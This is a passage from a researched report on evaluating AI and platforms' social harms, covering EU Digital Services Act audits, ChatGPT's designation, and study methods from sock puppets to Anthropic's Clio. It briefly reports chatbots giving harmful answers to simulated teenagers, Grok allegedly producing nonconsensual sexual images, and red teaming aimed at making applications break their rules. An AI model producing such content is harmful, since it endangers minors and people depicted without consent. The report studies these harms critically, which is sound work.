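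More data would settle some of this dispute, such as whether repeated rejection lengthens unemployment, but not whether it is unfair for one person to bear most of the rejections or how much unfairness society should accept in return for cheaper hiring. Weidinger and colleagues argue that every evaluation involves value judgments like these, starting with which harms to measure. They think decisions about what is safe enough need to come from a legitimate source, such as expert groups, democratic institutions or a fair process that includes the people affected.

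### Who evaluates these harms now?

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough count of social impact evaluations so far. It covers 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 sources published afterwards, 211 of them entirely from third parties. It scores each on seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

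A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 enough detail to understand the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third parties' evaluations averaged 2.64.

The gap is real, but these averages probably overstate it. A developer's report scored 0 on every topic it left out, but an outside study usually entered the sample because it evaluated one of the topics, and it lost no points for omitting the other six. The scores also measure how fully an evaluation was reported, not how good it was.

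Half of the release reports had nothing on sensitive content, even though it was the topic developers covered most often. Two-thirds had nothing on bias, and 83% had nothing on privacy. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, so developers evidently knew how to do it and stopped. One of ten people interviewed from developers said of bias that "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate, and that evaluations often run only if they help the business or "if regulation forces us".

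Outsiders can't fill every gap in developers' reporting. Only 8% of developers' release reports covered the working conditions of data labellers and content moderators, and none of the outside evaluations did. A researcher can test a model for bias from a laptop, but needs the company's help to learn how many people labelled its training data, in which countries and for what pay. Environmental effects are also partly hidden, because some operators won't reveal where their data centres are, and the emissions from a given amount of electricity depend on the location.

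The study also left out effects on society as a whole, such as changes in trust, inequality or the concentration of power. Reuel and colleagues considered only properties of a model that someone can assess without knowing how people will use it. This was sensible for a study of model releases, but it means readers would learn little about most of the harms described above, even from a perfect score on all seven topics.

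### The case for leaving these questions to others

Auditors may be the wrong people to assess harm to society. Financial auditors check a car company's accounts, but nobody expects them to judge whether cars have been good for cities. An audit also needs suitable criteria, and there are none for how much loneliness or unemployment from a chatbot is acceptable. If an auditor set its own, a private firm paid by the developer would be making a political decision.

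Other institutions also have better tools than auditors. Statistical agencies and health authorities collect data on whole populations over decades, while an auditor usually sees one company for a few weeks. Social scientists can compare many companies and countries. Regulators answer to elected governments, and courts can hear both sides and award compensation. Weidinger and colleagues similarly think that developers should have the main responsibility for testing capabilities, companies that build products should study how people use them, and public bodies and other third parties are often best placed to assess systemic impact. All 13 worked at Google DeepMind, and this division is convenient for a developer, but their arguments about expertise, access to public data and long-term responsibility are sound.

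The weakness in this argument is that the other institutions often depend on evidence that only the company has. Courts would have particular trouble with the chatbot that raises the rate of a serious condition from 70 to 71 in 100,000. With 1.2 billion users, that would mean 12,000 extra cases a week. But the chatbot would have caused only one in 71 of its users' cases, so no user could win in court with these statistics alone, because they could not show that the chatbot more likely than not caused their condition.

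Social scientists have the skills to study such effects but often can't get the data. The hiring study was possible because one supplier agreed to share its records, and the researchers' access ended in December 2025. Regulators can demand records if the law allows it, but they first need to know which records exist and whether they are accurate.

Auditors could help with that last problem without judging society as a whole. They could check whether OpenAI had applied its definitions consistently, whether it had counted all active users, how many cases its software missed, and whether senior managers had seen the result. They would then give an opinion on whether the 0.07% figure was accurate. Public health researchers could then investigate the cause, and a regulator could decide what the company had to do.

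This division of labour would work better than asking auditors to do everything or nothing, though it would bias attention towards harms that somebody has already defined. Bogen describes a range of inquiries, from open-ended exploration of possible harms to the measurement of one harm against a fixed benchmark. Specific measurements are more likely than broad exploration to make a company act, but also more likely to miss a harm that nobody expected. Bogen warns against pursuing specific measurement at the expense of exploration and concludes that no single kind of assessor can carry out the whole range.

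Someone also has to take responsibility for harms that span several companies. Bommasani and colleagues want government agencies to monitor how many employers rely on the same hiring software and to obtain suppliers' records where necessary. American agencies already collect figures on the race and sex of large companies' employees, but these are anonymous totals for each employer, so they can't show whether ten employers rejected the same person.

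## What have the European Union's yearly audits of large platforms shown?

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, and to pay an outside firm to audit this work every year. Auditors reported on 19 services in 2024 and 23 in 2025, the largest attempt so far to audit risks of this kind. *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) cites the DSA audits as a precedent for compulsory outside assessments of general-purpose AI.

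### From risk assessment to opinion

The strictest rules apply to services that reach at least 45 million people in the EU each month, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission decides which services qualify and enforces these rules itself. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Under Article 34, each service must look for *systemic risks* that arise from its design, its algorithms or the way people use it. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists the risks that the law names: the spread of illegal content; harm to human rights; harm to public debate, elections and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, children and people's physical and mental well-being. The company must repeat the assessment every year and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. Article 35 then requires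 the company to take proportionate and effective measures against the risks it found. The DSA doesn't specify how much risk may remain.

Article 37 of the DSA requires the audit, which covers almost all of the company's duties under the law, from handling systemic risk to replying promptly to people who report illegal posts. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but the DSA and a supplementary regulation from 2024 limit the relationship. The auditor can't have sold the company related services in the year before the audit, can't sell it any in the year after, and can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. Its fee can't depend on the result.

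The auditor must reach reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels of assurance accountants use, and conclude "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" for each duty. Any conclusion other than "positive" must come with recommendations, as Google notes in its response to its second audit. The company must then publish what it will do about them.

### What the auditors concluded

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). For example, EY audited Google Search, Deloitte audited Booking.com, and KPMG audited the Chinese marketplace AliExpress. The consultancy FTI audited X. Of the 19 services, only AliExpress and X changed auditors for the second round.

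KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) is the fullest comparison of the two rounds, though KPMG is partly reviewing its own work.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published audits | 19 | 23 |
| Audits with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

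In 2025, auditors gave 19 services a negative overall opinion. They gave the pornography site Stripchat a fully positive opinion and Snapchat a "positive with comments" one, and gave no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram.

A reader learns very little from the overall opinion, because a single negative conclusion makes it negative. If a platform has 50 duties and a 6% chance of failing each one independently, its chance of failing none is 0.94⁵⁰, or less than 5%. A platform that sends some emails late gets the same overall opinion as one that neglects children's safety. The duty that platforms failed most often in 2025 was the clerical one of promptly telling people what had happened to their reports of illegal content, for which 43% of conclusions were negative.

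The rise in positive conclusions is also less reassuring than it looks. In both years the three shares add up to 100%, so they evidently leave out the duties on which an auditor reached no conclusion, and these included some of the most important ones. KPMG gives these figures for 2025:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks (34.1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
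| Consider how recommendations, advertising and so on affect them (34.2) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Keep the supporting documents (34.3) | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Reduce the risks (35.1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Protect minors (28.1) | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Give researchers public data (40.12) | 67% | 10% | 0% | 24% |

Auditors were most often satisfied when they only had to check that documents existed and least often when they had to judge whether a company's measures worked.

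Differences in how auditors report their conclusions can also distort comparisons between platforms. In 2024 Wikipedia was the only platform without a negative conclusion, but in 2025 it had the highest share of negative conclusions. Its auditor had given one conclusion for each article of the law, and KPMG counted that conclusion once for every duty within the article. Wikipedia's compliance may have worsened, but probably by less than its ranking implies.

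Companies are still publishing the third round. Some had not yet published when Scott and Jahangir (2026) reviewed it on 1 December in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*.

### Two auditors on the risk to children at X

FTI audited X between March and August 2024, and its findings appear in X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024). X told FTI that about 3% of its users were minors. FTI found that X determined users' ages from what they entered themselves, without strong checks.

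FTI found that X had a policy of not advertising to minors but couldn't reliably identify them, so some might see advertisements anyway. X also hadn't assessed the risks of each of its recommender systems, the algorithms that choose which posts people see, and it had no good measurements of whether its safeguards worked. FTI concluded that X's measures were ineffective in reducing systemic risks. It recommended robust age checks, labels and filters to keep unsuitable posts away from minors, and better measurement of the safeguards.

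FTI gave negative conclusions on X's duties to consider how its systems affect systemic risks (34.2) and to reduce those risks (35.1). According to Albert, no other first-round auditor gave a negative conclusion on systemic risk.

FTI's argument is sound, since a platform that doesn't know who is a child can't protect children in particular. But the argument is about controls, and the 72 points in FTI's summary include no estimate of how many minors saw harmful posts, how often X recommended those posts, or what happened to the minors afterwards. FTI also accepted the 3% figure as the reason X didn't have to write simpler terms and conditions for young users, though the figure is doubtful because it comes from a company that couldn't reliably tell who was a minor.

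X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It argued that the Commission was still investigating, that the law was unclear and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. It then hired the accounting firm BDO for the next audit.

BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers 75 duties. BDO reached no conclusion on ten because the Commission was investigating. These ten included both duties that FTI had found X to be breaching. For another 14, BDO assessed only the design of X's procedures because nothing had happened during the audit period to test them. X got "positive" or "positive with comments" on the remaining 51. These included the separate duty to protect minors under Article 28, although FTI had found X's controls for minors insufficient a year earlier. X may have improved them in the meantime, or the two auditors may have set different standards.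 According to BDO's report, X is responsible for interpreting the duties and developing benchmarks where necessary.

The change of auditor looks like opinion shopping. X could expect BDO to say less than FTI because BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry group that advises auditors to withhold many conclusions while the Commission is investigating. The DSA's independence rules don't prevent this, since they restrict the auditor's ties to the company but let the company replace an auditor it dislikes.

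### The Commission's findings on the same platforms

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, and the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* describe three breaches, which can be compared with what the auditors had found:

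- The Commission found that X's paid blue checkmark deceived users and exposed them to scams. FTI had found that X lacked a proper process for preventing manipulative design, but its summary didn't identify the checkmark as an example.
- The Commission found X's public database of advertisements unreliable and not transparent enough. FTI had judged that the database complied, although it called searching it potentially impractical.
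- The Commission found that X put obstacles in the way of researchers seeking public data. FTI's summary said that X was prepared to answer requests from officially vetted researchers for other data, but that nobody had made one.

BDO, the cautious auditor, reached no conclusion on any of the three, while the critical auditor got one partly right. The Commission's decision may not be final, because X is challenging the fine in court with the support of the US government (Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*).

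In 2026 the Commission turned to systemic risk and children's safety. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes most of the cases below.

| Service | What auditors concluded | What the Commission did in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pornhub | Negative overall in 2025 | Preliminary finding that its risk assessment and age checks were inadequate |
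| Stripchat | Fully positive in 2025 | The same preliminary finding |
| Snapchat | Positive with comments in 2025 | Opened an investigation into grooming, recruitment into crime and age checks |
| Facebook, Instagram | No conclusion on systemic risk in 2024, no overall opinion in 2025 | Preliminary finding that their assessment of risks to under-13s was "incomplete and arbitrary" |
| TikTok | No conclusion on systemic risk in 2024 | Preliminary finding that its design was addictive |
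| Temu | No audit published by December 2025 | Fined €200 million, partly for a risk assessment based on general information about online shopping |

The Commission also found TikTok at fault in July 2026 over adults' access to children's accounts, according to Euronews' *EU finds TikTok failed to keep children's accounts private from adults* (2026).

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the auditors. The Commission chooses cases that already look suspicious, has years to investigate them, and may look at a different period. Companies can also still respond to its preliminary findings. Even so, the opposite audit results for Pornhub and Stripchat are hard to explain if the Commission is right that both had inadequate risk assessments and relied on users to declare their own age. For Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, the auditors declined to give a conclusion on systemic risk, so there is none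 to compare with the Commission's findings.

Auditors and the Commission can also both be right because they answer different questions. No auditor gave a negative conclusion in 2025 on the DSA's rules for recommender systems, which require a platform to explain roughly how its recommendations work and to offer a version that doesn't profile the user. The Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok, Facebook and Instagram concern whether personalised recommendations, infinite scrolling and autoplay are addictive, and a platform could explain its recommendations clearly and still have an addictive feed. Auditors can judge design, however. KPMG mentions one that gave a platform a negative conclusion in 2025 because of infinite scrolling and time-limited offers.

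### The critics and the replies

Albert argues that auditors mostly checked procedures. For example, the DSA requires an extra risk assessment before a company launches a feature with a critical impact. At least three first-round auditors advised their clients to write clearer policies on when to do one, but they didn't suggest that any particular feature should already have had one. That judgment would have required them to decide what counts as critical.

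Much of the problem is the lack of benchmarks. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, a 2025 critique from the DSA Observatory, notes that platforms set some of the benchmarks for their own compliance. BDO warns that different but acceptable benchmarks can produce "materially different measurements", and that a risk assessment may miss new kinds of event. Two civil society groups compared the first two rounds of risk assessments and found "no meaningful evolution" in how companies describe and address threats to elections (EPD's *The Digital Services Act*).

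Readers also can't see much of the evidence. FTI's published report omits the names of the audit team, and FTI declined to attach proof of its expertise because the report would be public. FTI also said it gathered less evidence in some areas because X considered the information commercially or legally privileged. Albert reports that researchers generally struggled to determine which methods and evidence auditors used. The DSA lets companies remove confidential material from the public version, but the Commission receives the full report.

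The auditors' main reply is that the law is open to interpretation. KPMG attributes the many "positive with comments" conclusions on systemic risk to the law's broad wording, and asks for more guidance. The request is reasonable, since accountants have no special authority to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Auditors have a weaker reason for giving no conclusion during an investigation. The European Contact Group argues that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor hasn't seen, and BDO adds that it didn't know what benchmarks the Commission was using. But an opinion only has to rest on the evidence available to the auditor, and FTI gave one while stating that it didn't prejudge the Commission's decision. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. In DeAngelo's terms, an auditor who always withholds a conclusion during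 an investigation has no chance of reporting a fault where the regulator already suspects one. Auditors who feel unable to give a conclusion could still publish the facts they found.

By December 2025 the Commission hadn't formally responded to this practice, according to Albert. It has done more about benchmarks. In July 2025 it published guidelines on protecting minors, which say that asking users to declare their age isn't enough. In *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in Compact, KPMG staff expected companies to follow the guidelines or explain why not, and auditors to challenge their explanations. That has begun to happen. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare themselves with the guidelines. Pornhub argued in its 2026 assessment that checking every visitor's age would threaten privacy and drive people to less safe sites. FTI, now Pornhub's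 auditor, rejected the argument and rated the platform non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

The Commission and national regulators also used the reports to identify the most common systemic risks, according to Scott's *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (2025). The Commission has asked the public for evidence on how well the DSA is working (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*), which gives it a chance to decide what auditors should do during investigations.

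### Data for researchers

The DSA lets researchers study platforms without relying on auditors. Article 40(12) gives qualifying researchers, including those at nonprofits, a right to data that is already public on a platform, which helps when they need more posts than they could copy by hand. Article 40(4) also lets researchers whom a national regulator has vetted obtain non-public data to study systemic risks or judge whether a company's measures against those risks are adequate. The regulator sends the request to the company, which then has 15 days to ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would create a security problem.

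The detailed rules on vetted researchers' access to platform data took effect only on 29 October 2025, so the first two rounds of audits provide little evidence of how well that access works. KPMG found that companies had procedures in writing but had received no requests during the 2025 audit period. About half of the 2025 audits treated the duties as not applicable.

AlgorithmWatch, the German group that gave up its Instagram study in 2021, is one of the first users of vetted access. It is investigating whether Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers in search results, harm media pluralism by taking readers away from news sites. An auditor could check whether Google had considered this risk, but AlgorithmWatch is trying to find out whether the harm is happening.

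### ChatGPT's first audit

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties that come with this status (European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation.

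It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the auditor will have to examine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that many conversations involve no web search. The designation clearly applies when someone asks ChatGPT where to vote and it looks up the answer, but ChatGPT may never search the web for a lonely teenager who confides in it every night. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages, which suggests that the designation should be read narrowly. But they argue that the chat function could be one of the "related systems" that companies must also assess. OpenAI's auditor will need to settle this early, because most of the emotional harms people worry about would arise in ordinary chat.

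Even on the narrow reading, Vermeulen and Lemoine expect OpenAI to assess how ChatGPT chooses, ranks and cites its sources, how this affects elections, health and news publishers, and how its new advertising system works. An auditor who followed the usual practice would check that OpenAI had documented these risks and matched each one to a safeguard. To judge whether the safeguards work, the auditor would also need to test samples of real conversations and check OpenAI's counts of distressed users.

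OpenAI also changes its models several times a year. Each important change could require a risk assessment before launch, so the auditor would have to decide which changes were important. Auditors in the first round avoided making that judgement.

X's latest risk assessment shows how a company can define an AI risk too narrowly. The Commission is investigating whether X's chatbot, Grok, produced sexual images of people without their consent. Scott and Jahangir report that X acknowledged that AI makes such images cheaper to create, but treated them mostly as something users upload from elsewhere. An auditor who accepted that description would check how X removes uploaded images, and might never test what Grok itself will produce.

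The first platforms under the DSA had a year after their duties began to complete an audit, and up to three more months to publish it. On the same timetable, OpenAI's first audit would finish around January 2028 and be published by about April.

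## Which methods could assess effects on society across millions of users?

OpenAI's auditor can't determine from the company's risk documents whether ChatGPT makes people lonelier or worse informed. Researchers can test for such effects in several ways. They can run some of the tests from a laptop, but for others they need the company to change its product or open its records.

### Simulated users

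Researchers can set up *sock puppets*, which are accounts for invented people, make each one behave in a set way and record what the system shows it. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds to test ChatGPT on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. It judged 53% of 1,200 answers to its 60 prompts harmful. This showed that the safeguards could fail, but the group chose the prompts, so the 53% doesn't measure how often real teenagers get harmful answers.

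Comparing two accounts is usually more informative than watching one. If the accounts differ only in stated age and do the same things at the same time and place, age probably explains any consistent difference in what they see. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) audited advertising on TikTok with simulated minors. It covered four topics from one location over ten days, so results might differ in another city or month. It also lists low reproducibility and short-lived results as common weaknesses of such audits.

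AI can now run these accounts at scale. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) based its personas on survey data and had a language model act out each one. A model may behave unlike a real person, for example by clicking on too many news stories. The paper argues that such biases cancel out when each persona is compared only with itself under different conditions. That works if the bias is the same in both conditions. If the model clicks on sensational posts unusually often, and one condition contains more of them, some of the bias will remain.

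Researchers can use simulated users to measure what a system shows people, but not how it affects them. If a model playing a user writes that it feels lonely after a month of chatting, that is a prediction about how people would feel. *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (2025) argues that researchers must check such predictions against real behaviour. Fake accounts also often break a company's terms, so researchers who use them may need a legal safe harbour.

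### Data and questions from real users

Volunteers can share what a system actually showed them, as AlgorithmWatch's volunteers did with their Instagram feeds. For *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024), about 200 people collected the advertisements they saw on Facebook in three rounds, roughly a week apart. The researchers randomly chose some of them to click "See less" on a topic, either parenting or weight control, while the rest only shared their advertisements. Clicking "See less" did not significantly reduce the number of advertisements on that topic, but only 74 people clicked it, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

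The main weakness of donated data is that donors choose to take part. People willing to share their chatbot conversations probably differ from those who confide in a chatbot about an affair or an illness. Donors may also delete the most revealing conversations, which are often the ones an auditor most needs.

Users can also help decide what to investigate. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) treats ordinary users who work together to expose harmful algorithmic behaviour as a new kind of third-party auditor. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) describes a more organised version, in which 21 people took part across three workshops. Participants practised by checking TikTok's explanation of its recommendations against the Digital Services Act. They then scrolled through Wikipedia's search results for "chemist", discussed them, and tested a search tool the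 researchers had built.

A group of twenty-one people is too small to show how common a problem is, but its members may think of one that the experts missed. For example, in a study of teenagers and chatbots, researchers might plan to count hours of use, while the teenagers might care more about whether their friends have stopped replying to messages.

### Changing what people see

Researchers need to change a system for some users and measure how they respond, because observation alone can't separate the system's effect on people from their reasons for using it. A *sociotechnical audit* combines this kind of test of users with a test of the system itself.

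Researchers studying online advertising this way built a browser extension and paired participants at random. The extension recorded the advertisements each person saw for one week, then spent the next week replacing them with advertisements meant for the person's partner. The 244 people who finished rated their interest in their own advertisements at 3.89 out of 7 on average, and in their partner's at 2.74. But after a week of seeing their partner's advertisements, people's interest in them was about 17% higher than before the swap. Repetition may therefore explain part of the apparent success of targeting.

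The method's great advantage is that the company didn't have to agree to any of this. An auditor could use a similar extension to make a chatbot's replies less affectionate before they reach the user. The extension wouldn't work in phone apps, and the advertising study covered only a desktop browser. Everyone in that study switched in the same week, so it had no group whose advertisements stayed the same. Of the 402 people who completed sign-up, 158 didn't finish the study.

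In a study reported in 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice, or with a more engaging voice. People who used it more were lonelier at the end. But the researchers assigned the version, not the amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to chat more. Everyone had a chatbot, so the study also couldn't show whether they would have been better off without one.

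### Field tests with ordinary users

In a *field test*, ordinary people use a system for a realistic task, and assessors study both the conversations and the users' reactions. The US standards institute NIST tried this in its ARIA programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot. The applications had to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan meals around dietary needs, or plan a trip.

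NIST tested the applications in three ways. Testers ran scripted prompts. Red teamers tried to make the applications break their rules. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) says this exercise took place in September and October 2024 and was open to the public. Field testers used the applications normally, then answered questions such as whether they trusted the application and would cook the meal it suggested. Specialists labelled 508 conversations, marking, for example, whether the application had broken a rule.

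NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher means riskier:

| Application and task | Scripted prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trip planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The scores aren't comparable between applications, but they show how much each application's result depends on the testing method. Scripted prompts made application B look much safer than field testing did, and made C look much riskier. The script for C included awkward requests, such as a barbecue for someone with coeliac disease, which ordinary users may rarely make.

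These results come from an early trial of the method. *Branching Out* (2025) reports that the data on users' perceptions came from only 19 field testers and the red teamers, and that the scores don't yet account for measurement uncertainty. The tasks were also stand-ins, with television spoilers representing private or dangerous information. NIST hopes that larger field tests will show how often using a system helps or harms people, and which people it affects. *Reality Check* (2025) adds that developers would struggle to train a model for the test, because nobody can predict what thousands of people will ask. Short sessions still can't reveal harms that take months to develop.

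### Experiments run with the company

The largest experiments on a platform's social effects took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Academics ran them with researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms and could change people's feeds and record what they saw.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested whether political echo chambers make people more extreme. The researchers recruited 23,377 consenting Facebook users and, for a randomly chosen group, moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups down the feed for three months. These posts made up 36% of what this group saw, compared with 54% in the control group. In surveys, the researchers found no measurable effect on eight attitudes they had named in advance, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims.

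The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 *standard deviations* (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) or more. A slightly smaller effect could still matter across a whole country. If attitudes follow a bell curve and about 16% of people count as extreme, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations would raise that share to about 19%.

Other experiments in the project also found little effect on attitudes. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* studied 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram, removing political advertisements from some users' feeds for six weeks before the election. It detected no effect on turnout, polarisation or political knowledge.

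These results do not rule out an effect of social media on American politics. The experiments changed the feeds of tens of thousands of people, while most of their friends, politicians and news organisations carried on as before. If Facebook's algorithm had led newspapers to write angrier headlines, people in both groups would have seen them, so comparing the groups would not have revealed the effect. The experiments also lasted three months, a short time compared with the years most users had already spent on the platform.

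### Who controlled the election research?

Facebook (2020) invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, to observe the project and comment on it publicly. Wagner attended hundreds of meetings over three years and concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but he called it "independence by permission" and said it shouldn't be a model for future work.

Wagner described what Meta and the academics each controlled in the study in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. The academics took no money from Meta, chose the methods and had the final say over the papers. Nyhan and colleagues reported that the terms didn't allow Meta to block publication. But Meta paid for the study, kept the raw data and refused to test new designs for its feeds. It could also reject requests on legal or privacy grounds.

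Meta also influenced which papers came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with the feed experiments, which they privately expected to find the smallest effects. Wagner accepts that there was also an innocent reason for this order, as the feed papers were the quickest to finish. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claimed that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". By Wagner's account, the academics were free to interpret the results but could study only what Meta made available.

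A later dispute over one of the project's experiments showed why this matters. The experiment gave some users a feed with the newest posts first and compared them with users who kept the normal algorithm. It included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, 2023). On Facebook, untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the feed for users who kept the algorithm than for those with the newest-first feed.

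But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm during the experiment to limit false claims about the election. Using other data from Meta, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around that time. If the control group's exposure fell by that much throughout the experiment, and the newest-first feed was unaffected, the normal algorithm's advantage without the changes would have been about 22% instead of 41%. This is a rough calculation because the periods and definitions don't match exactly.

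The original researchers replied that their conclusions still held for the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Meta said it had been open about the changes, but Wagner recalled little discussion of them among the researchers. The random assignment was sound, but readers could easily have taken the result as a description of Facebook in normal times. Any future agreement should require the company to give researchers a dated log of every significant change.

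### Summaries of real conversations

Chatbot companies hold records of conversations that no survey could match, but these records are too private to hand over and too numerous to read. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic built to analyse conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in five steps:

1. An AI model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
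2. Software groups similar answers together.
3. A model gives each group a title and a short description.
4. The system deletes groups with too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.
5. Analysts see the descriptions and how common each group is, but not the conversations.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. It put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. An analysis of 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio also found networks of accounts producing spam, which no single conversation would have revealed. But it doesn't capture what people do after they close the chat, and it tends to miss rare events because it deletes small groups.

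An outsider can direct such a tool without seeing anyone's messages. In 2026 Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR write their own questions, and ran each team's set on about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that the Stanford team found people delegating consequential work to Claude in over half of conversations. The Oxford team found that users were more positive when Claude was warmer, though this doesn't show which caused the other.

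This research too depended on Anthropic's permission. Anthropic chose three groups it already knew, paid for the analysis, and removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the categories, mainly because they described ways around its safeguards. It had no right to block unflattering findings, and it published the data the teams received. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from those data and failed. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) doubt that this audit was demanding enough. They found in tests on a local copy of Clio that its protections can fail.

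The answers also depend heavily on how researchers word their questions. If they ask what went wrong in each conversation and don't allow the answer "nothing", the model will find a fault in every one. Anthropic dropped one of the Oxford team's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading categories.

An auditor could measure these errors by having people label a sample of conversations whose users had agreed to share them. The labels would show how often the tool catches real cases (its *detection rate*) and how often it wrongly flags other conversations (its *false-alarm rate*). Epidemiologists correct imperfect medical tests with the formula

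true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For instance, if the tool flags signs of loneliness in 4% of conversations, detects 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, the true share is (0.04 − 0.02) ÷ (0.80 − 0.02), or about 2.6%. The auditor would also need to confirm that the company had drawn the sample at random and run the agreed questions.

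### Monitoring borrowed from public health

Public health agencies don't wait for one perfect study. They collect reports of harm, survey the population repeatedly and compare places.

*Incident reports* can reveal a problem nobody was looking for. In 1964, after the thalidomide disaster, Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme for reporting the side effects of medicines. The AI Incident Database has collected reports, largely from the news, since 2020. Such reports can't be used to calculate a rate of harm, because many victims never report and nobody knows how many users there were.

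Drug regulators partly get around this by comparing products. If 30 of 200 reports about one chatbot mention self-harm (15%), compared with 100 of 2,000 reports about others (5%), the threefold difference would be a good reason to investigate. But the chatbot might just attract younger users or more press attention.

*Repeated surveys* include people who never file reports. If researchers ask a random sample the same questions every year, they can see whether loneliness is rising and among whom. But even with 10,000 people a year, a rise from 30% to 31% could be due to chance, and a clear rise could have many causes.

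*Comparing places before and after adoption* gets closer to identifying a cause. Facebook opened to American colleges a few at a time from 2004. In a 2022 paper, Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with changes at colleges still waiting. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. Unlike the 2020 experiments, this comparison included effects that spread between friends, because whole colleges gained access together. It relies on the assumption that the colleges would otherwise have followed similar trends.

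ChatGPT became available in most of the world at once, so no similar comparison exists for its launch. But companies often introduce new features gradually, and a regulator could ask them to randomize the order in which regions receive a feature. This would take little extra effort and allow a much fairer comparison.

### A worked design: does a chatbot make teenagers lonelier?

To answer this question for one popular chatbot, an assessor could start with workshops where teenagers and parents help choose what to measure. The main outcome could be loneliness, which participants would report on a standard questionnaire at the start and after 4 and 12 weeks. They could also keep a diary of time spent with friends, a measure that depends less on mood.

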